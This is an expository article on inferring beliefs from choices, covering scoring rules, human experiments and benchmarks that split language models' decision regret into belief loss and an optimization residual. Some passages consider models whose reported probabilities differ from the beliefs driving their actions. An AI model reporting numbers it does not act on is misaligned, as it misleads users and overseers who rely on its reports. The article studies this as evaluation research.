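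Savage's theorem gives a unique probability because it assumes that a prize has the same value in every state. In "State-Dependent Utilities" (1990), Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane used two currencies to show how the inferred probability depends on this assumption. In a simplified version of their example, a dollar will buy either 100 yen or 150 yen tomorrow, and an agent is indifferent between a ticket paying $1 in the first case and one paying $1 in the second. If a dollar has the same value in both cases, the agent must think the two exchange rates equally likely. But the tickets can also be described as paying 100 yen and 150 yen. If it is instead a yen that has the same value in both cases, and twice as many yen are worth twice as much, indifference requires 100p = 150(1 − p), where p is the probability of the first rate, so p is 0.6.

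Both descriptions satisfy the axioms, and each has its own "unique" probability. In general, an observer can raise the probability of a state and lower the value of every outcome in that state by the same factor without changing any predicted choice.

The problem matters in practice whenever an agent has a stake in the event. If hail would ruin a farmer's crop, $100 may be worth more to the farmer after a hailstorm than on a fine day. The farmer will then bet on hail more eagerly than a neighbour who has the same beliefs but no crop at risk, or less eagerly if government aid makes money matter less after a storm. Paying for accurate reports doesn't solve this. *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (Hossain and Okui, 2009) cites a proof by Karni and Safra that no scoring rule can recover the probability from an agent with a stake in the event unless the experimenter fully knows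 the agent's utility.

### Goals and planning errors

So far we have assumed that the agent chooses sensibly, given its beliefs and desires. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They imagine an AI system that watches a person and tries to work out what the person wants. To make the task as easy as possible, they assume the system already knows what the person would do in every situation.

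One way to model a person is with a reward function, which gives the person's goals, and a planner, which turns goals into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's biases and mistakes, including those that come from false beliefs. A system that uses this model must split the person's behaviour into these two parts.

Their first theorem is that any behaviour fits any goal. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the goal is. Applied to a forecaster whose warnings keep losses low, their argument allows all of these explanations:

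| What the forecaster wants | How the forecaster chooses |
|---|---|
| Low losses | Takes the action that serves the goal best |
| High losses | Takes the action that serves the goal worst |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed list of actions |
| To perform the actions on that list | Takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward |

Most people would choose the first explanation because the others seem contrived. Scientists often justify such preferences with Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are more likely to be true. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and show that favoring simpler explanations doesn't help.

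The argument starts from the simplest pair of goal and planner that fits the behaviour. Running that planner on that goal produces the full list of actions, and a few more lines of code turn the list into "wants nothing and follows the list" or "wants to do whatever is on the list". These empty explanations are therefore at most a few lines longer than the simplest explanation. The forecaster who wants high losses is about as simple as the one who wants low losses, since two minus signs convert one into the other. All of this assumes a programming language in which such conversions are short.

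Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation of human behaviour is much more complex than the empty ones. One of their examples is an experiment in which irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. A full account of a person's planner would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people disagree about what counts as rational, and that centuries of work have produced no simple procedure for separating goals from mistakes. The problem with minus signs doesn't depend on this conjecture.

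People guess each other's goals all the time, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody can learn them from behaviour alone.

This conclusion is less damaging than it may appear, because an observer can reasonably rule out that a model trained to follow instructions is secretly trying to maximise losses from hail. More modest alternatives are harder to dismiss. It is quite believable that a model weighs misses 3.5 times as heavily as its instructions require, particularly if its training rewarded caution.

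### Supplying the missing assumption

An experimenter can supply an assumption by paying in something whose value doesn't depend on the event. Experimenters often use draws from an urn because few people care, apart from the payment, whether the ball is red. People may care about hail, elections and wars for other reasons, and this can change how much the payment is worth to them.

An experimenter can also state the payoffs in the prompt. For example, they can tell the model that a false alarm carries a loss of 2 and a miss a loss of 8, and ask it to minimize the expected loss. They can then infer the model's belief from its choice, provided that the model adopts those losses, which models often don't do. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that all the models they tested, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, struggled to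 follow a loss function given in the prompt.

Under the choice method, a fault in the model's decisions then looks like a fault in its beliefs. For example, if the model that warns only above 50%, whatever the costs, thinks hail has a 30% chance, it stays silent at all nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, and the method assigns it a belief below 0.1. If it thinks the chance is 60%, it warns at all nine, and the method assigns it a belief above 0.9. An observer who relied only on its choices would conclude that the model is highly overconfident, when its actual fault is ignoring the costs.

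A control test can detect this. The experimenter tells the model that the chance of hail is 30% and records the thresholds at which it warns. If it switches to silence at a threshold of 0.6, it behaves as if it weighs misses 3.5 times too heavily, and the experimenter can correct for that when interpreting its choices about real weather. If it stays silent at every threshold, its choices reveal little about its belief. Theo Offerman and colleagues proposed a correction of this kind for people in 2009, using reports about known chances. The method assumes that the model accepts the stated chance and treats real hail the same way as the made-up case.

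### Paying people for honest numbers

Economists have spent decades trying to get honest probabilities from people, usually by paying for them. The standard payment is a quadratic rule, which converts the Brier score into money. Suppose it pays 1 − (1 − r)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − r² dollars if it doesn't, where r is the reported probability. If someone believes the probability is 0.80, reporting it honestly pays 96 cents if the event happens and 36 cents if it doesn't, and by their own estimate no other report pays more on average.

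But many people dislike risk. A common way to model this is to give x dollars a utility of √x, so that each extra dollar adds less than the one before. The person then chooses r to maximise

0.8 √(1 − (1 − r)²) + 0.2 √(1 − r²).

The person's best report is about 0.74, which pays 93 cents if the event happens and 46 cents if it doesn't. Compared with an honest report, this lowers the average payment by less than half a cent and raises the payment if the event doesn't happen. An experimenter who treated the report as the person's belief would underestimate their confidence.

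Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, addressed this by paying in chances to win a fixed prize. After the event, the experimenter draws a random number between 0 and 1 and awards the prize if the squared error of the report is below that number. A report of 0.80 therefore has a 96% chance of winning if the event happens and a 36% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of winning is 1 minus the expected Brier score, so it is highest for an honest report. Because the only possible results are winning and not winning, anyone who prefers winning should maximise the chance of it, whatever the curvature of their utility.

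Paying in lottery tickets was an older idea with a mixed record. Reinhard Selten and colleagues found in 1999 that such payments brought people no closer to risk-neutral behaviour and did worse than money. Hossain and Okui's own experiment was more encouraging, and Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, obtained similar results with 120 people. Participants saw the contents of an urn and stated the chance of drawing a red ball. When the true chance was 10%, 25%, 75% or 90%, risk-averse people's reports were off by an average of 15 percentage points with money payments and 9 with lottery payments. Money payments also drew their reports closer to 50%. The two methods did not differ significantly for people who were neutral towards risk or enjoyed it.

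Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, then asked whether the lottery payments were producing the honest answers. Students at the University of Pittsburgh saw a red urn and a blue urn, and the experimenters told them the chance that a random draw would select the red one. Their first task in each of ten rounds was to report this chance. The experimenters told everyone that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning an $8 prize, but showed only some groups how their chance of winning depended on their report.

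For a true chance of 80%, the rule offered the following:

| Reported chance of red | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Moving from 80% to 70% lowers the overall chance of the prize by one percentage point but makes the chance much higher if the blue urn comes up. Many students who saw the figures made this trade or a similar one. One explained that sticking to 50% gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn came up.

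Danz and colleagues counted any report that differed from the given chance as false:

| What participants saw | False reports, all cases | When the chance was 50% | When it was not 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full details of the payment | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| Full details and a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |
| No figures for the payment | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% |

The students who weren't given figures understood the task well enough to report the right number about four times in five. Giving students details that should have encouraged honesty nearly doubled the rate of false reports. In another group, which learned about the payments gradually through feedback, false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. A later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), concludes that the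 most popular payment methods discourage honest reports.

Distorted reports can change the conclusions of a study. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, which had found that men were more overconfident than women and that this helped explain why more men entered tournaments. Both findings reappeared only when participants did not see the payment figures.

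Results from another group are a problem for the choice method too. These participants made no report. They were told the chance of red and picked their favourite pair of lotteries from the menu. Most of them failed to pick the pair with the best overall chance, and their choices leaned towards the middle. An experimenter who inferred beliefs from those choices would have been wrong about a probability the participants already knew. The most accurate figures in the study came from people who stated a number without seeing how it would affect their pay.

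### Stated beliefs and play

Games let researchers directly compare what people say with what they do, because the best move depends on what the opponent is likely to do. In an experiment by Yaw Nyarko and Andrew Schotter (2002), pairs of people played a game with two options each for 60 rounds. Before each round, players stated how likely each of the opponent's moves was, and they were paid for accuracy under a quadratic rule. They then made the best move given their stated belief in about three quarters of cases, compared with the half expected from choosing at random.

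Miguel Costa-Gomes and Georg Weizsäcker (2008) found less agreement. Their participants played 14 different games with three options per player, choosing a move and stating their beliefs about the opponent. On average, they failed to choose the best response to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games, compared with the two thirds expected from random choice. They seemed to think harder about the opponent's incentives when stating beliefs than when choosing a move.

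This last finding supports the choice view, since it suggests that people reported a different belief from the one they had used when playing. But the mismatch rates alone could also be explained by players knowing what the opponent would do and responding poorly. Inferring beliefs from moves would hide such mistakes, because it treats each move as the right one for some belief.

### From people to models

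Some of these problems are specific to people. A model doesn't spend money, so it has no obvious reason to dislike risk in a payment, although it may have learned caution from human writing. Using lottery tickets as payment to correct for risk aversion may therefore be unnecessary for a model.

The deeper difficulty is that payment may mean nothing to a model. Hossain and Okui's proof assumes that the participant prefers winning the prize to not winning it. They reasonably describe this as hardly controversial for people, but it is doubtful for a model. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* points out that an experimenter can't easily make a promised reward credible to a model, and that it is hard to justify assuming the model has any particular utility. A prompt that offers $8 for an accurate forecast may change what the model writes, but the model doesn't receive the money. Training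 can provide a real incentive of a kind, by adjusting the model towards forecasts that score well, but that changes the model instead of measuring it.

Describing the scoring rule might still change the number a model gives, much as it did for people in the study by Danz and colleagues. Comparing prompts with and without the description would test this. Paying people for both a forecast and a related decision creates another problem, because they can use the decision to hedge the forecast. *Eliciting beliefs* (Armantier and Treich, 2013) shows that reports become biased when participants can hedge in this way, when payments grow, or when participants have a stake in the event.

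Reading beliefs from choices is more practical with models than with people. Asking people what they believe can influence what they do next, but an experimenter can ask a model for its probability in one conversation and its decision in another, so that neither answer affects the other. The experimenter can also repeat the same case with hundreds of different costs, which would bore a human participant.

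None of this removes the basic ambiguity between beliefs and preferences, and an observer has fewer clues about a model's preferences than about a person's. People share many desires, so an experimenter can usually assume that a participant wants more money, but nobody knows in advance how heavily a particular model weighs a missed diagnosis against a false alarm. To estimate those weights, Yamin and colleagues therefore ask models for a probability as well as a decision, and use the reported probability as a proxy for the belief. In companion work, they test whether such reports fit the decisions at all, without assuming a known utility.

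## The case for splitting the total loss into two parts

A forecaster who gives no warning before a hailstorm may have misjudged the chance of hail or weighed the possible losses badly. Scoring the forecast can reveal only the first mistake, and inferring the forecaster's belief from the lack of a warning makes the second mistake look like the first. Sun and colleagues try to separate the two mistakes by asking a model for both a probability and a decision. They state the possible losses in the prompt, then calculate how much the model would have lost by acting on the probability it reported.

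### Splitting the regret

The calculation involves three actions:

- the action the model took;
- the best action, which has the lowest expected loss at the reference probability;
- the belief-implied action, which would be best if the reported probability were right.

Write L for the expected loss of an action, always calculated at the reference probability. Then

belief loss = L(belief-implied action) − L(best action)

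optimization residual = L(action taken) − L(belief-implied action)

When we add these together, L(belief-implied action) cancels out. What remains is L(action taken) − L(best action), which is the total regret.

Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 3, a miss has a loss of 7, and the reference probability of hail is 40%. Warning has an expected loss of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and silence has an expected loss of 0.4 × 7 = 2.8, so the forecaster should warn. The decision threshold is 30%, so a report of 20% implies silence and a report of 45% implies a warning.

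| Reported probability | Belief-implied action | Action taken | Belief loss | Optimization residual | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | stay silent | stays silent | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 45% | warn | stays silent | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 20% | stay silent | warns | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

The two forecasters who stay silent have the same regret, but the split assigns it to belief for one and to the decision for the other. The forecaster who reports 20% and warns has no regret, because acting against the report avoided the extra loss that following it would have caused.

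Belief loss can't be negative, since no action beats the best one. The residual is negative whenever the model does better than its report implies. Sun and colleagues suggest that this may happen when a model decides using a different belief from the one it reports. A single negative residual is weak evidence of that, because a model that warned at random would also produce some. The pattern across costs is more informative. If the model that reports 20% switches from warning to silence between thresholds of 0.3 and 0.4, it is probably acting on a belief higher than 20%. If it warns at every threshold, it is probably ignoring the costs.

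The residual also doesn't measure how far a model departs from its own report. For a forecaster who really believes the probability is 20%, warning has an expected loss of 2.4 and silence 1.4, so warning is a mistake. It appears as a gain in the residual because the residual is calculated with the reference probability. A model that behaved like the forecaster in the table's second row half the time and like the one in the third row the other half would have an average residual of zero, even though it acted against its report every time. Sun and colleagues therefore have good reason to also count how often the action agrees with the report.

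### Earlier studies of people

Jason Hartline and Jessica Hullman, two of the method's four designers, had already worked on separating these errors in people. In *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023), they reanalysed an experiment that Alex Kale and colleagues published in 2021. Participants managed a fantasy sports team and saw charts of its predicted scores with and without a new player. Hiring the player cost $1 million in play money, and winning brought in $3.17 million. The team had a 50% chance of winning without the player, so hiring was worthwhile only if it raised the chance above 81.5%.

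Participants also estimated the probability that a random score with the player would beat a random score without. Each answer corresponded to one chance of winning, so Wu and colleagues could calculate the decision it implied. Someone who ignored the charts could earn about $1.57 million per round on average, and someone who used them perfectly could earn $1.77 million. Participants came fairly close to the higher figure with their actual decisions, but would have earned noticeably less by following their own estimates. In the terms used for models, they had a belief loss and a negative residual that offset much of it.

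The participants had still taken in a good deal of information from the charts but struggled to express it as a number. When Wu and colleagues recalibrated the estimates, by replacing each with the frequency of wins associated with it, the implied decisions became much better. The participants weren't paid for their estimates, which also concerned a quantity that was harder to read from the charts than the chance of winning.

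Wu and colleagues used the terms "belief loss" and "optimization loss", but defined them differently from Sun and colleagues. They imagined an ideal decision-maker who sees only a participant's responses and knows what usually follows each one. Any loss this decision-maker can't avoid is belief loss, and the rest of the participant's loss is optimization loss. Consider a forecaster who says 90% when the chance of hail is 60%, and 5% when it is 10%. The ideal decision-maker could read 90% as 60% and 5% as 10%, so there is no belief loss on this definition. On the definition for models, following the 90% at a threshold of 0.7 does produce a belief loss, because the correct probability is below the threshold and the right decision is to stay silent.

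Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, distinguished more stages at which a person can go wrong. People may start with the wrong prior belief, misread the evidence, update incorrectly, or choose badly given the belief they reach. They may also misunderstand the task. The belief loss for models combines any errors in the prior, in reading the evidence, in updating, and in reporting the final belief.

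Hullman and colleagues also argued that researchers can't blame losses on bias unless participants had enough information to work out the best decision. Participants who don't know the penalties for different errors have to guess them, and the researcher can't tell a bad decision from a sensible one based on a different guess about the penalties. Of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that reported flawed human judgement, only 10 met this standard in even one condition. The tests for models are meant to meet it by including both the evidence and the penalties in the prompt.

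### A benchmark with known probabilities

Sun and colleagues built a benchmark from small tables of made-up data. Each row has zero, one, three or five features, each 0 or 1, and an outcome, also 0 or 1. The model receives a new row without its outcome and estimates the probability that the outcome is 1. In separate conversations, it decides whether to label the row positive at each of the nine decision thresholds from the hail test.

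The chance of a positive outcome depends only on how many features are marked 1. With five features, there are 50 earlier rows for each possible count from zero to five, or 300 rows in total. If the new row has three features marked 1 and the reference probability is 40%, then 20 of the 50 earlier rows with three 1s had a positive outcome. The researchers used 49 reference probabilities, from 2% to 98%, and shuffled the rows into five orders for each. They averaged the five reported probabilities to reduce the effect of row order.

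The prompt for the probability also described a quadratic scoring rule and explained that honest reporting has the highest expected score. This could have affected the reported probabilities, because details of a similar rule led many students in the experiment by Danz and colleagues to misreport a probability they knew.

To compare regrets across different pairs of costs, Sun and colleagues divided each regret by the larger cost in the pair. The regret of 1.0 in the hail example becomes 1/7, or about 0.14. On this scale, a model that decided by tossing a coin would average about 0.22 over the whole benchmark. A model that reported 25% when the reference probability was 40%, and acted on its report, would average only 0.016 over the nine thresholds, so a small average regret can reflect a sizeable error in probability.

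The tests covered ten models, most of them with different amounts of reasoning (working through a problem before answering). With zero or one feature, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning had no regret at any threshold. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did equally well with high reasoning. The table gives some averages for the harder cases.

| Model and reasoning | Three features: belief loss | Three features: residual | Five features: belief loss | Five features: residual |
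|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| GPT-5.5, none | 0.007 | 0.022 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, medium | 0.008 | 0.003 | 0.029 | 0.000 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, none | 0.009 | 0.051 | 0.014 | 0.043 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.016 | 0.007 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, none | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.026 | −0.010 |
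| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, none | 0.017 | 0.131 | 0.031 | 0.061 |

Models that were perfect on the simple tables lost more as the number of features grew, and most of the increase was belief loss. GPT-5.5 without reasoning, by contrast, already had large residuals with zero or one feature, where the probability is a simple frequency. Several other models also had larger residuals than belief losses when they used little or no reasoning, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 had small residuals even with reasoning off.

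With five features, Gemini 3.5 Flash at high reasoning had a negative average residual, so its decisions were better than its reports implied. From its reports alone, a researcher would have expected a total regret of 0.026, but it was actually 0.016.

Sun and colleagues also compared the reported probabilities with beliefs inferred from the decisions. A belief can be inferred this way only if the model switches from one label to the other at most once as the threshold rises. GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning always met this condition. Without reasoning, it did so in 82% to 90% of cases, depending on the number of features. Qwen 3.6 met the condition in only 45% of cases with three or five features. In the other 55%, no single belief could account for its choices under the stated costs, so no belief could be inferred from them.

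### Errors or a different reading of the data

Belief loss could grow because models struggle with harder inferences, or because they estimate probabilities from only a few rows. The prompt doesn't specify that only the number of features marked 1 matters, so a model could reasonably use only the earlier rows with exactly the same features as the new one. With five features, ten different patterns have two features marked 1. These patterns share 50 rows, so each has about five, and the frequency in those five rows can be far from the reference probability.

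Sun and colleagues recalculated the results using the frequency among exact matches as the reference. Average total regret fell by 18% with three features and by 25% with five. For GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning, it fell from 0.021 to about zero with five features. The belief losses with five features changed roughly as follows:

| Model and reasoning | Reference based on the number of features | Reference based on exact matches |
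|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium | 0.017 | 0.003 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, medium | 0.029 | 0.011 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, none | 0.014 | 0.034 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, high | 0.022 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, minimal | 0.011 | 0.026 |

Reasoning made the beliefs of GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite worse when measured against the original reference, but much better when measured against the alternative. This would make sense if the models used their reasoning to find and count the matching rows.

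Neither reference is clearly right. Five rows are a small sample, and a careful statistician might also give some weight to similar rows. But Hullman and colleagues' standard for human studies requires giving participants enough information to identify the best decision, and the tables with three or five features arguably don't meet it. The results for models without reasoning depend less on this choice. Under the alternative reference, GPT-5.4 Mini's residual falls only from 0.043 to about 0.035, and GPT-5.5's from 0.019 to about 0.017.

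### Giving the model the probability

A positive residual can mean that a model applied the costs badly, or that it used a different probability from the one it reported. Sun and colleagues separated these explanations by giving GPT-5.5 the probability it had reported earlier, without the data, and asking it only to decide. They compared this with asking for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, and with asking for both in one conversation. The table shows how often the decision matched the belief-implied action.

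| GPT-5.5 | Separate conversations | Same conversation | Probability supplied without data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium reasoning | 98.4% | 99.8% | 100% |
| No reasoning | 87.0% | 89.9% | 87.7% |

With medium reasoning, the model applied the costs almost perfectly when the prompt supplied the probability. Its few mismatches in separate conversations therefore probably came from using a different probability when deciding. Without reasoning, it chose the wrong action about one time in eight even when the prompt supplied the probability. It seems to have had trouble applying the costs, although it may not have fully accepted the probability it was given.

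The control changes how the results should guide improvements. Mismatches with reasoning should be addressed by making the estimates more consistent, and mismatches without reasoning by making better use of the estimates. Both show up as residuals, so the split alone isn't enough to determine which fix is needed.

### Risky choices with stated odds

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), a larger study that also supplied the odds, gave 20 models and 360 people in the United States choices between gambles like these.

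| Option A | Option B | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 and 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.7 and 0.8 |

Each pair of gambles also had a version with losses instead of gains. The researchers compared the answers with those of an imaginary chooser who always takes the option with the higher expected payoff. The choices of the leading reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with this chooser's. GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and other conversational models had correlations below 0.5. For people, the correlation was 0.14, probably because the researchers picked gambles that tend to draw people away from the higher expected payoff.

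These results fit with the finding that some models make poor decisions even when they know the probabilities. However, the prompts asked for a choice, in some versions with a brief explanation, and didn't tell the model to maximise its expected payoff. Taking 3,500 for certain over an 80% chance of 5,000 is ordinary caution, which may be a preference rather than a mistake. Because the prompts stated the odds, we can be fairly sure what the model believed, but we still don't know its preferences.

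Swapping the order of the options is a cleaner test, since a preference between two gambles shouldn't depend on which one comes first. Conversational models often changed their choices after the swap, while reasoning models almost never did. Pairs of open models from the same family, one trained in mathematical reasoning and one not, showed a similar divide. The researchers used only three basic pairs of gambles, so the pattern may not hold for all kinds of decision.

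In another version, the models saw 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option instead of the odds, so they had to work out the odds as well as choose. The leading conversational models' choices moved much further from the payoff-maximising benchmark, while the leading reasoning models' choices changed only moderately. People's choices moved slightly closer to the benchmark. Bad estimates of the odds are the natural explanation for the conversational models' shift, but Ge and colleagues never asked the models for their estimates, so they couldn't rule out that the models estimated the odds well and then used them differently.

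### When the costs are unknown

People who ask a model for advice rarely state how bad each kind of error would be. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin and colleagues estimate how heavily a model seems to weigh each kind of error, then ask whether its losses come from wrong beliefs or from weighing errors differently than the user does.

In their tests, a model reads a description of a patient and gives a probability p that the patient has a condition. In a separate conversation, it chooses between diagnosing the condition, ruling it out and deferring the decision. Suppose the model behaves as if a false positive has a loss of 1, a false negative a loss of 4 and deferring a loss of 0.5. Ruling out the condition has an expected loss of 4p, which is less than 0.5 when p is below 0.125. Diagnosing it has an expected loss of 1 − p, which is less than 0.5 when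 p is above 0.5. The model should therefore defer when p is between 0.125 and 0.5. An observer who knows the model's probabilities can find these two thresholds from its choices and use them to calculate the relative losses.

Real choices are less tidy, so Yamin and colleagues use a standard statistical model from economics, the multinomial logit. It assumes that

chance of choosing an action = exp(−expected cost of that action) / sum of exp(−expected cost) over all three actions.

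The model is more likely to choose actions with lower expected losses, but it doesn't always choose the action with the lowest. The researchers pick the losses that make the observed choices most probable. They interpret only the ratios between the losses, because larger losses combined with more random behaviour would produce the same choices.

The data covered structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. The heart and diabetes cases came from patient and survey records, and clinicians designed the statistical networks for the other two. The researchers tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. They also asked each model what the relative costs should be. The table shows how often each model's decisions matched the best action given its costs and a probability. That probability is the one the model reported, except in the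 last column.

| Model | Costs the model stated | Costs fitted to its choices | Costs fitted after supplying the reference probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 90% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 91% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% | 99% |

The fitted costs described the models' behaviour much better than the stated costs did, but the researchers had chosen them to fit those same decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time, which implies a deferral cost near zero. A model that always defers matches that cost perfectly whatever it believes, so a high score doesn't necessarily show that it weighs probabilities against costs.

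After fitting the model's costs, Yamin and colleagues simulate two corrections. To estimate the loss due to different preferences, they replace the model's costs with the user's and keep its reported probabilities. To estimate the loss due to factual error, they keep the fitted costs and replace the reported probabilities with the reference probabilities.

These estimates don't always add up to the total. In the hail example, the reference probability is 40% and the user's costs are 3 and 7. A model reports 20%, treats both errors as equally bad, and stays silent. If we correct only its probability, 40% is still below its own threshold of 0.5. If we correct only its costs, 20% is still below the user's threshold of 0.3. Either way, the model stays silent and the regret remains 1.0. Making both corrections removes it. The split for known costs would count the whole 1.0 as belief loss, because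 it works out the belief-implied action from the user's costs.

Yamin and colleagues tested their simulations by adding the user's costs to the prompt. Losses fell more in the cases where the simulation predicted a larger reduction, with a correlation of 0.56. The correlation rose to 0.91 when the simulation instead used the costs implied by the models' decisions after the prompt change. This higher figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers estimated those costs from the same decisions whose losses they were trying to explain.

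If supplying the reference probability had corrected only the models' beliefs, the simulated and actual reductions in loss should have risen together, but their correlation was −0.26. The correlation rose to 0.75 when the researchers also let the fitted costs change. When the prompt included a probability, the models deferred less, as if the cost of deferring had risen. Supplying a probability may therefore change more than the model's information, so the GPT-5.5 control should also be read with caution, although its prompts stated the costs.

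### Costs, outcomes and reports

The size of each part depends on the costs. A wrong probability adds to the loss only when the decision threshold lies between it and the reference probability, so a model can have little belief loss and still give poor probabilities. The adjustment for scale also affects the size of each part. A regret of 1.0 becomes 0.2 when both errors cost 5, but only 0.11 when they cost 1 and 9. Sun and colleagues advise comparing averages only within a task that keeps the same costs and reference probabilities.

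A more serious limitation is that the belief loss requires a reference probability, and nobody knows the correct probability of an election result. The residual doesn't require one. A researcher can estimate its average from outcomes, by comparing the losses from the model's actions with the losses it would have had by following its reports. Suppose a model reports a 45% chance of hail on each of 100 days and never warns, and hail falls on 40 of them. If the loss is 3 for a false alarm and 7 for missed hail, the model loses 280. Following its reports would have meant warning every day, with 60 false alarms and a loss of 180. The difference is 1.0 per day, the same residual as in the worked case. This method requires enough events, and the model's actions must not be able to influence them. The belief loss remains unknown, because outcomes don't reveal which action was best under the correct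 probability for each day.

The hardest problem is that both parts depend on the probability the model reports. Sun and colleagues don't assume that this is the model's true belief, but if it isn't, the two losses are easy to misread. A model might privately put the chance of hail at 40%, warn for that reason, and report 20%. The split gives it a belief loss of 1.0 and a residual of −1.0, although its only fault is in reporting. Another model might privately put the chance at 20%, stay silent for that reason, and report 40%. This model handled the costs correctly and was wrong about the weather, but it has no belief loss and a residual of 1.0, so it appears to know the odds and ignore the costs. Teaching it to weigh costs better wouldn't help.

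Yamin and colleagues face the same problem when they estimate costs. When they added random noise that changed the reported probabilities by about 10%, the typical cost ratio moved by at most 2.5%. Averaging five reports for each case moved it by less than 2%. A consistent bias would distort the estimate more. Suppose a model with two options acts whenever it believes the probability is above 30%, which implies that a miss is 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. If its reports always halve the odds, it will seem to act whenever the probability is above about 18%. The estimated ratio will then double to 4.7, and repeating the question won't expose the error.

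## The case for testing whether reported probabilities guide action

Splitting the regret makes sense only if the reported probability influences the decision. If a model writes "20%" because forecasts often contain that number, and then chooses whether to warn in some other way, the belief loss measures the error in a number that did not affect the choice.

Some researchers therefore think that a reported probability must be shown to reflect a model's belief before anyone relies on it. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* proposes two tests. Sufficiency means that, once we know the report, we learn nothing more about the truth from the model's action. Monotonicity means that the model's choices shift consistently in one direction as its reported probability rises. Both tests need only reports, choices and outcomes, so they work on models whose internals are secret. Neither requires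 knowing how the model weighs different errors.

### Knowing more than it says

Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of hail on each of 100 days, and hail falls on 30 of them. In separate conversations, it decides whether to issue a warning for each day. The counts below are invented.

| | Days | Days with hail | Share with hail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model warns | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Model stays silent | 60 | 6 | 10% |
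| All days reported at 30% | 100 | 30 | 30% |

The reports are perfectly calibrated, but they rate all 100 days as equally dangerous, while the model's actions separate dangerous days from fairly safe ones. Something in the weather data must have affected the model's decisions but not its reports. If the reports had contained everything relevant that the model used, hail would have occurred on about 12 of the 40 days with warnings and 18 of the 60 days without, or 30% of each.

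Write θ for the truth (1 for hail, 0 for no hail), p for the report and a for the action. Sufficiency requires that

Pr(a | p, θ) = Pr(a | p)

for every action. Among days with the same report, the model should warn equally often whether or not hail is coming. In the table, it warns on 24 of the 30 days with hail (80%) and on only 16 of the other 70 (23%).

We can measure the size of the failure by how much knowing the actions improves a prediction. Here it lowers the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.15, a 29% reduction.

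Recalibration can't fix the problem. If we relabel every report of 30% as 40%, the same 100 days will still have identical reports, even though the system acts differently on some of them than on others.

### Choices that follow the report

When there are only two actions, monotonicity is simple. If a model warns on 40% of the days when it reports a 30% probability, it shouldn't warn less often on the days when it reports 60%. A third option complicates this. For example, a doctor who can defer a diagnosis may defer more often as the probability rises from 10% to 40%, and then less often as it rises to 80%.

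To handle this, the researchers give each action a value d, which is how much better the action is when the patient has the condition than when the patient doesn't. They multiply each action's d by how often the model takes that action and add up the results. The total,

Σ qₐ(p) dₐ,

where qₐ(p) is the share of cases with report p in which the model takes action a, must not fall as p rises. In this invented example, d is 0 for ruling out the condition, 0.5 for deferring and 1 for diagnosing it.

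| Report | Rules out | Defers | Diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.10 |
| 40% | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0% | 30% | 70% | 0.85 |

Deferral rises and then falls, but the total keeps rising, so the model passes.

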